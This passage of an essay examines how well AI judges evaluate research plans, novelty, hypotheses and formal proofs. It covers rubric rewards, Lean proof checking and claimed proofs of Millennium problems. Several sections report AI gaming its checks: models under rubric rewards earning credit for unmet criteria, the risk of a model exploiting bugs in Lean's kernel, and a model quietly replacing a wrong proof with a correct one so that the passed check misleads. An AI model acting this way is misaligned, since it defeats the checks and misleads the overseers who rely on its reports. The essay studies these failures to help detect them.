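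The reviewers had read the full papers, including results that the models never saw. To check whether this explained the errors, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. By the researchers' labels, the models still approved 64.8% of the unsound proposals, almost exactly the same rate as by the reviewers' labels for those 327. The published percentages imply that the researchers and reviewers agreed on 260 of the proposals, or 80%, and that the researchers rejected 50 of the 119 that the reviewers had considered sound. Some of the disagreement is noise, because only one researcher judged each proposal. But a plan may also lack some of what makes a finished study convincing, so it would be unfair to expect a perfect score from any judge on this test.

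Ho and colleagues also looked for the cause of the leniency. When they replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model therefore takes the methods into account and catches absurd mismatches, but it misses the subtler faults of real proposals. Giving a judge access to related literature helped only a little. At its most balanced setting, a system that retrieved earlier papers still approved about 66% of the unsound proposals. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family were no stricter. The 2-billion-parameter model rejected 31% of unsound proposals, and the 35-billion-parameter model rejected 19%. Newer models may do better, but the literature search result suggests that missing facts are not the main problem.

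### When judges call a question novel

Judging novelty requires knowing what other people have already asked and what a specialist would find obvious. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, introduced RQ-Bench to test how well AI models judge novelty. It contains 1,434 research questions that AI models reconstructed from 746 recent computer-science papers. For each question, six models read the earlier work behind it and each wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, how well they addressed a gap in the literature, and how non-obvious they were. The researchers compared the best of each model's five scores with the score of the question reconstructed from the paper.

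When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' question in 27.2% of cases, and ties were common. When they saw the questions side by side, that share rose to 49.1%. Two human experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing which question came from a model.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
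|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, and with the AI judges on only 22% to 40%.

Part of this disagreement comes from the design, which gave GPT-5.5 five attempts and the authors one. If a judge scored all six questions at random with no ties, one of the model's five would come first five times out of six, or 83% of the time, and Gemini preferred GPT-5.5 82% of the time. Gemini's scores were not random, since the weakest model beat the authors in only 39.5% of its side-by-side comparisons, but the 82% is weak evidence about the quality of a typical GPT-5.5 question. The five attempts can't explain why the experts leaned the other way. Expert 1's preference is too strong to be luck, while Expert 2's 28 to 19 could easily be. The authors'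 questions were also hard to beat, because they came from published papers among the most cited in their subfields.

The experts complained that many of the model's questions were small variations on one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the judges rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, again from 0 to 3. Gemini gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and GPT-5.5's an average of 1.35, even though the researchers counted only the broadest of the model's five questions each time. So Gemini, which had praised GPT-5.5's questions, could recognize that they were narrow when given a criterion for narrowness. A developer who grades novelty should probably grade narrowness separately instead of expecting a novelty score to reflect it.

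### Do judges prefer novel ideas or familiar ones?

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) write in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that existing evaluation methods, including AI judges, can favour familiar ideas over novel ones. This seems to conflict with the results on RQ-Bench, where judges rated what models wrote as highly novel.

However, Rajwal and colleagues cite earlier work for this statement and don't test it. Their experiment covers 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines. For each paper, GPT-5 received a summary of the background, the research question and sixteen hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own, and had to list the five most plausible. The paper's hypothesis came first 16.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random choice, and appeared among the five 41.7% of the time, compared with 31%. They also report that the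 paper's hypothesis beat a wrong one in only 37.4% of pairwise comparisons, which is worse than chance. But this figure counts the paper's hypothesis as ranked last whenever GPT-5 left it off the list. Counting the unlisted hypotheses as tied gives about 57%, so GPT-5 was weak at this task but did better than guessing.

The researchers' own method doesn't ask for a verdict. It measures how predictable a model finds the text of each hypothesis:

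score = average over the hypothesis's tokens of −log P(token, given the background, the question and the preceding tokens)

The method scores each hypothesis by how hard its tokens (words or parts of words) are for a language model to predict, and the lowest score wins. Seven small open models ranked the right hypothesis first 33% of the time on average, twice as often as GPT-5. One variant reached 53% with a model of only 1 billion parameters, although this was the best of 14 combinations and the researchers selected it after seeing the results. The method seems even more likely than a judge to favour the familiar, since it rewards predictable text. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly detect fluent writing, because experts wrote the real hypotheses.

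The two studies therefore don't conflict, because RQ-Bench tests judgments of novelty and the Oak Ridge study tests judgments of plausibility. A judge could rate almost any question as novel if it mentions a gap and still choose the hypothesis closest to the textbook. To find out whether judges do both, researchers would have to vary how familiar the same ideas are and collect ratings of both novelty and plausibility, which neither study did.

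A simpler explanation is that judges barely distinguish between ideas. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that they tend towards "medium novelty" even when their own written reasoning supports a different rating, and *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale. If two ideas get nearly the same rating, an irrelevant feature can decide between them. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) identifies writing style as one candidate, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) lists others, including the order of presentation and cues about authority. This may be why so many ties on RQ-Bench turned into wins for the models when the judges saw the questions together.

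### Training a model on research rubrics

Developers also use criteria like these as rewards. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. A language model extracted from each of a set of published papers a research goal and a list of features that a good plan should have. A second model cut each list to ten criteria. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans against the ten criteria, and counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan satisfied all seven general requirements, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was based on the share of criteria met, with a penalty for exceeding a length limit. The researchers added the limit because early runs had produced much longer plans.

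One goal asks for an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before they use a software tool. Five of its ten criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as needing no manual work. The other five evidently come from the paper's own solution. One of these requires learning by trial and error. The grader can check for that in the text of a plan, but a good plan that takes another approach loses the point.

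Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. On medical papers and new papers from several sciences, a jury of leading models did the grading, and scores rose by 12% to 22% in relative terms. The experts' preference is better evidence than the jury's scores because the experts had no part in the reward. But nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether they would have worked. Ho and colleagues mention earlier research in which the gap between an idea's promise and its results could widen once people tried it.

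*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) bases more of the reward on what human researchers went on to do. An AI judge's opinion of the proposal counts for a third of the rubric reward, agreement with the main choices in a real paper for another third, and overlap between the two lists of citations for the rest. A proposal that fails basic validity checks gets none of the three. The citation overlap is calculated mechanically. If a proposal cites 10 papers, the real paper cites 20, and 6 appear in both, those 6 make up 60% of the proposal's citations and 30% of the real paper's. The citation score is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.4.

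The trained system scored 14.0% higher than the best open-source alternative on 277 papers it had not trained on. However, the judge was Qwen3.6-27B, the same model the researchers had trained to write the proposals, so these scores are weaker evidence than a blind comparison by experts.

### Satisfying the rubric without improving

A model can also earn more reward while its answers stop improving or get worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. They used the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated

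exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly earned credit that was for criteria the answers did not meet rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

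These mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, when the answer only implied the required content, or when the answer was only roughly on topic. Avoiding these mistakes doesn't require scientific knowledge. The third criterion in the solar-cell example could lead to the first mistake because it requires both a modest conclusion and a statement of uncertainty. Splitting it into two criteria would be safer.

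Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better judge doesn't solve the whole problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that required an answer to state something, for example that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, which met more of these criteria, but the judges without the rubric rated them lower for factual correctness and relevance. Those judges are AI models too and may be wrong about the facts, but a rubric that gives points for required statements and takes none away for false ones rewards a model for saying more. A stock sentence such as "further research is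 needed" could also earn credit for stating uncertainty.

*MetaRubric* (2026) found a similar split when training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics. Rewards rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. This doesn't always happen. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), models trained with rubrics also scored higher with two judges that had the correct answers but not the rubric. The gain was small, for example from 0.637 to 0.648 with one judge.

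Developers can watch for the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge regrade answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps and tracks how many criteria only the training judge accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores.

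Researchers can also test a rubric before using it. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first AI-written rubrics for scientific writing scored a model's text 4.2 points above text by human experts. After five rounds of revision, the rubrics scored the experts' text 2.8 points higher on papers not used for the revisions. The early versions had penalised experts for deliberate omissions and rewarded polish as if it were skill. This test works because the researchers assumed that the experts wrote better, but for a new hypothesis, nobody can say in advance which version should score higher.

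### How much does a sound method prove?

In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration, physicists working in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team had spent months checking its clocks and distances, the effect was about six times its estimated uncertainty, and the physicists invited others to look for an error. In 2012 the team itself found a badly connected optical-fibre cable in the timing system, and the corrected measurements agreed with the speed of light. A judge grading design, statistics, sources and stated uncertainty would have had good reason to pass the original report, because nothing in the text could reveal a loose cable. A judge that knew some physics might have rejected the result because it contradicted relativity, but it would then have been judging truth rather than method.

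Sound work can also reach a false result by chance alone. Suppose researchers test 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. Half of the true hypotheses and half of the false ones get a sound experiment, and the rest get an unsound one. Every experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. When there is no effect, a sound experiment still reports one 5% of the time, and an unsound experiment does so 30% of the time.

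| Experiments | True effects reported | Spurious effects reported | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Unsound | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| All | 160 | 315 | 34% |

Knowing that an experiment was sound raises the chance that the reported effect is real from 34% to 64%. But a developer has only the judge's opinion of the design. If a judge approved sound and unsound designs at the average rates that Ho and colleagues measured against their researchers' labels, 37% of the approved reports would be true, hardly more than the 34% with no screening. At GPT-5.4's rates, the share would be 43%.

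Even the 64% for sound experiments would fall to 14% if the base rate were 1% instead of 10%. Surprising hypotheses are probably true less often than conventional ones, so a rubric that rewards novelty as well as soundness will tend to favour claims for which a sound method is weaker evidence of truth.

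## When can a proof checker replace the judge?

A well-designed experiment can still give a false result, but if a proof's starting assumptions are true and every step follows from earlier ones, its conclusion must be true. Confirming that every step follows is hard, and the validators that Nie and colleagues tested often missed errors. A proof checker is a conventional program that checks each step mechanically, so its verdict can serve as a verifiable reward. It needs no knowledge of the subject, so it works as well on a theorem nobody has proved before as on one from a textbook.

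### From a statement to a checked proof

The main cases from 2026 all use Lean, a programming language that, according to The Indian Express, Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean relies on a correspondence between logic and programming. A statement acts as a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. This is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

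```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement to be proved. Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share, defines an even number as one of the form r + r. The next two lines use this definition to write a as r + r and b as s + s. The last line gives r + s as the number whose double is a + b, and a tool named omega does the arithmetic. Lean expands these commands into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. If the last line gave r + r instead, Lean would report an error.

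Users don't have to trust omega, or an AI that writes the whole proof, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. Referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to a computer check, and the formal version took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

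A developer learns much less from a failed check than from a passed one. The theorem may be true even though this proof has a gap, or the AI may have failed to translate a good proof into Lean. To show that a claim is false, someone has to prove its negation. A proof checker therefore either accepts a claim or abstains. Its precision is very high, and its recall depends on how much the models can formalise.

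### What a passed check leaves open

A passed check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, but not that the formal statement is the one the author announced. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defined "prime" as "odd" by mistake, the theorem would be trivial, since every even number n is 1 + (n − 1). Lean would accept the proof, and the statement would still look like Goldbach's conjecture. Lean's own conventions can cause subtler errors. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when it works with whole numbers that can't be negative.

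A proof can also assume what it is supposed to prove. An author can add the conjecture as an axiom, or fill a gap with the keyword "sorry", which Lean allows with a warning. This is easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that AI-written Lean code contains useful evidence, but only after some tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria from that post:

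1. The formal statement correctly expresses the problem.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid according to several independent checkers.

Software can test the last three. The first needs people who understand the problem, or an AI judge with the same knowledge.

The fourth criterion requires several checkers because a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs, and he published two reports on kernel bugs in August alone. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof would have a reason to exploit such a bug. Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions.

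Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so con-leche isn't completely independent of the kernel. A compiler bug could also still cause a wrong verdict, so the developers made a second version in Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Agreement between these checkers is much better evidence than agreement between AI judges that learned from the same text.

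### Navier–Stokes: a checked theorem with a different proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which concerns whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and Lean code for a proof that it can. According to *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier--Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), the code proves that a breakdown can occur in three dimensions when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also proves that one can occur without any outside force under the Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid.

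A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, reported that the code doesn't contain the same proof as the paper. One step in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on). To control the first m derivatives of the output, the paper needs limits on the first m + 4 derivatives of the input:

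‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Here F is the input, N⁻¹F is the output, C is a constant that depends on m, and the subscript gives the number of derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs more derivatives, m + 5, for the same conclusion. The paper adds up a series whose terms shrink like 1/k³, while the code uses terms that shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires one more derivative. The two also differ in how they put an upper limit on an effect of pressure. The paper uses only a measure of the fluid's velocity, while the Lean version also uses a measure of how sharply the velocity changes from place to place and reaches its limit by a different argument.

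Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but the written argument still needs referees.

A much simpler example shows how a mismatch can arise. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product equals −1, but the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model instead returned a proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the check had passed might have concluded that the original proof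 was right.

The same thing can happen in training. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the code, a model that receives a wrong proof to translate gets the most reward by replacing it with a correct one. This is fine if the developer wants to know whether the theorem is true. But if the criterion is whether the explanation is correct, a judge still has to compare the explanation with the code.

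Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and no program can solve it. Their result concerns methods that must work on every mathematical text, so it doesn't rule out comparing one particular paper with its code. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under four minutes, although the researchers had told it which step they suspected.

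### 722 manuscripts and one sceptical verdict

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's repository lists 300 of the remaining 719 main results (42%) as formalised in Lean. According to Xena, around 45% of the papers have at least some Lean code.

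None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, which is weak evidence that formalisation catches errors. A single mistake led to all three withdrawals, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one of those. The papers that have Lean code aren't necessarily correct either. According to Xena, as of 12 November nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the release.

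Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release. She writes in Information Age (2026) that it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is an anecdote about one conversation, and Lee doesn't name the result, so readers can't check whether it has since proved correct.

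Even if they could, the verdict alone would be weak evidence. A rejection is evidence of an error only if the judge rejects wrong results more often than right ones. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of wrong proofs of famous conjectures and 90% of right ones. If half of the proofs in a batch are wrong, the chance that a rejected proof is wrong is only 51%. A judge could easily behave this way, because almost every announcement of such a proof in its training data was probably mistaken. It could reject a proof based on the title, without finding a fault in the argument.

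In another case, the result survived. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude was at first sceptical of its own new result about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann Hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version that passed a standard validation tool. A specific objection, such as the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw its papers, is far more useful than either model's general doubt because someone can check it.

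Writing quality is not a safe guide either. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician, points out in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that bad writing used to reveal weak mathematicians, whereas AI can make a wrong proof look convincing. Bad writing also doesn't make a theorem false, even if it would lead an editor to reject the paper. A colleague of Lee's said he would have done so with one paper in the October release because it was so hard to follow.

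### Yang–Mills: is it the theorem that OpenAI announced?

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. Its predictions match measurements extremely well, but mathematicians haven't proved that its equations define a consistent theory without approximations. Proving this, called existence, is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. The second half is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap.

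On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of existence. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quotes the timetable. A model had produced a written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI waited to announce it until the Lean version was complete, on 16 October. Even then, OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI called for the proof to be released immediately.

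Lean couldn't check whether the definitions and problem statements in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, so the committee concentrated on comparing them, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. By 10 November, they were satisfied and had published the code, which is about a million lines long. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

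Their later account shows why this comparison was necessary. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues therefore wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. A developer who relied only on Lean would have accepted the weaker theorem. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research behind the proof, a problem Lean doesn't check for.

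Woit disputes that the accepted theorem is the one OpenAI announced. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes existence proofs that rely only on compactness. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of better and better approximations has a limit, but establishes little about the limit's properties. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind and doesn't establish the mass gap or comparable properties.

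Both people who wrote the official description have been more favourable. Arthur Jaffe sits on the committee that approved the proof, and Edward Witten calls it a very important milestone, though he doesn't say in the *Mint* article whether it meets the exact terms of the problem. Their opinions matter a lot, but the disagreement is about what the problem requires, and rerunning the checker can't resolve that.

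The committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November and marked it as unassessed. It covers further theories, including one that OpenAI had presented as completing the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the first assessments of this material highly incomplete and rejects OpenAI's description of it.

### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann Hypothesis

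On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to how the primes are spread along the number line. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

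The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. They could do this so quickly partly because Mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. In words, it is:

*If zeta(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.*

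The statement mentions 1 because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, while Lean gives every function a value for every input. Specialists had settled such details before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. In the Yang–Mills case, physicists had to work out what the formal theorem should be while reviewing the proof. Whether the statement was settled before the proof matters more to a developer than the length of the code.

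Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement. The communities then ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind them. The theorems also cover a broader version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

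On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it the following day. But a checkable proof of this length may explain little. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, which was 265 pages long on 22 November, derives the Riemann Hypothesis from thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright.

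The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication before it considers awarding the prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The listing reflects this procedure and is not evidence of a flaw in the proof.

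### Does an unreadable proof count as knowledge?

Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand the whole proof. In his announcement, he warned that his description of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense" and said that the Lean code should settle any doubt. He promised to study the argument and write it up properly. OpenAI postponed its Yang–Mills announcement until the formalisation was complete, saying that the work was long and complex. It says it released the October manuscripts to enable further progress in mathematics. In both cases, the company relied on Lean to establish that the result was true and left much of the explaining for later.

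Tao supports formal checking but doesn't think it makes AI results as valuable as traditional ones. He told Live Science that requiring AI to write in a formal language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs. But in an October lecture, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that further "blind optimization" of it alone now harms mathematics. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports his observation that the new results lead to far fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than traditional breakthroughs do.

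Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, goes further and asks whether a theorem counts as proven if nobody can understand the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, notes that there are already papers with twenty authors that no single person fully understands. The comparison only partly fits the Riemann proof, because each of the twenty authors understands a part, whereas even Alpöge had yet to master some parts of the Riemann proof when it was released.

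Buzzard isn't satisfied with the companies' approach either, and says they are doing only one part of the job. He and six co-authors support formalising mathematics on a large scale, but warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Mathematicians have accepted computer proofs before. In 1976, researchers used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Confidence in the result grew gradually, helped by a later, simpler computer proof.

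Whether a proof like Alpöge's is enough depends on what someone wants from it. Many theorems in number theory assume the broader version of the hypothesis. If a theorem needs only the part about Dirichlet L-functions, mathematicians can now drop the assumption without understanding why it holds. Someone who wants to know why the zeros lie where they do has gained much less so far. Lean can check only whether a theorem is true, so a developer should use a separate criterion for whether the accompanying explanation is correct and understandable.

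### Why most scientific claims are out of reach

The same method works for some software because programs, like theorems, are formal objects. The Lean FRO lists a Microsoft Research report on using Lean to verify encryption algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Such a proof shows that code meets its specification, a formal description of what the code should do. A specification, like a formal theorem, can be wrong or incomplete, so someone still has to confirm that it describes what users need. Many programs also have goals that are hard to state formally, such as a clear layout.

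For empirical claims, a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Lean could confirm that the p-value in the invented solar-cell report is wrong, but not that anyone made the forty cells or measured them properly. In the OPERA case, a formal proof would have reproduced the error, because the calculation was valid but relied on incorrectly recorded times.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts axioms without testing them, so adding measurements as axioms doesn't help it judge claims about the physical world. Suppose an AI proves that an idealised crystal conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. Lean could check every step of the proof, but not whether the real compound behaves like the idealised crystal. Even a complete proof that Yang–Mills theory exists would show only that the mathematics is consistent. Physicists trust the theory as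 a description of nature because its predictions agree with measurements.

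## When should a judge wait for an experiment?

An AI judge can withhold its verdict on a claim about the physical world until someone has made the relevant measurement. Waiting takes time and money, so a developer has to decide which claims are worth the wait. The developer also has to decide how much to trust the measurement.

### From a claim to a scored prediction

Take the invented solar-cell report, in which a new salt appeared to raise efficiency by 1.0 point. Deferring to experiment on this claim takes four steps:

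1. **Turn the claim into a prediction that can fail.** A second laboratory will make 100 cells with the salt and 100 without, and the cells with the salt will average at least 0.5 points more.
2. **Record the judge's probability before anyone knows the result.** The judge gives the prediction a 70% chance.
3. **Run the test, or wait until somebody does.** The difference turns out to be 0.2 points, so the prediction fails.
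4. **Score the judge and the claim.** The judge's Brier score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A judge that had said 20% would have scored a better 0.04.

A single result is weak evidence about either judge. Suppose a developer collects 100 such predictions and 30 of them come true. A judge that said 30% every time would score 0.21 on average without knowing anything about individual claims, so 0.21 is the score to beat. A judge that said 60% for 40 of the claims, of which 24 came true, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 came true, would beat it with a score of 0.15.

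The failed prediction counts against the claim but doesn't refute it. If efficiencies vary as much as in the original report, and the salt adds either 1.0 point or nothing, this test gives the right answer about 96% of the time. A claim with a 50% chance of being true before the test has a 4% chance after failing it.

A vague prediction can come true without showing much. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that the model whose forecasts most often matched later papers also wrote broader forecasts. Even a precise prediction may not separate rival explanations. According to the solar-cell report, the salt repairs defects in the crystal, but higher efficiency wouldn't confirm this, because the salt might raise it by making the layer thicker. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test in which models design experiments for simulated copies of real laboratories,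 Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting a mechanism without a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

### Which claims are worth the wait?

The value of a test depends on whether it could change the verdict. Take the earlier penalties of 4 for accepting a wrong claim and 1 for rejecting a correct one, with no option to abstain, so that the judge accepts only above 80%. A judge that is 70% sure the salt works has to reject the claim now, at an expected loss of 0.70. If it waits for the test and follows the result, its expected loss is

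0.3 × 0.04 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.04 ≈ 0.08

so the test is worth running if it costs less than 0.62 on the same scale, including the cost of the delay.

If the judge is 99.5% sure of a claim, a failed test would lower its confidence to 89%, and it would still accept the claim. If the judge is 10% sure, a passed test would raise its confidence to about 73%, which is still too low to accept the claim. A single test wouldn't change the decision in either case, but a second success would raise confidence in the unlikely claim to 98%. A developer who tests surprising hypotheses should therefore plan to test them more than once.

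This calculation assumes that 70% really means 70%. Research on how well models predict experiments gives reason to doubt it.

### Can models predict experiments in the natural sciences?

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested how well 15 models predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Specialists wrote 405 questions from studies published after 31 March 2025, later than the models' training data. Each question describes the set-up and what the researchers measured, but not what they found. About 40% are multiple-choice, 32% ask for a written prediction, and 28% ask for a number that must fall in a range the specialists set. The models had no web search, so they couldn't look up the papers.

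The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts in their own subfields got about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn roughly 10% overall if each had one right answer out of four.

The experts were much better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. But the models did better on questions that the *experts* had rated feasible. So a developer who wants to know which claims can be judged without an experiment should ask specialists, even if a model then makes the prediction.

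Background facts chosen by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but background the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. Similarly, a reference answer written by the judge itself did not help in the finance test.

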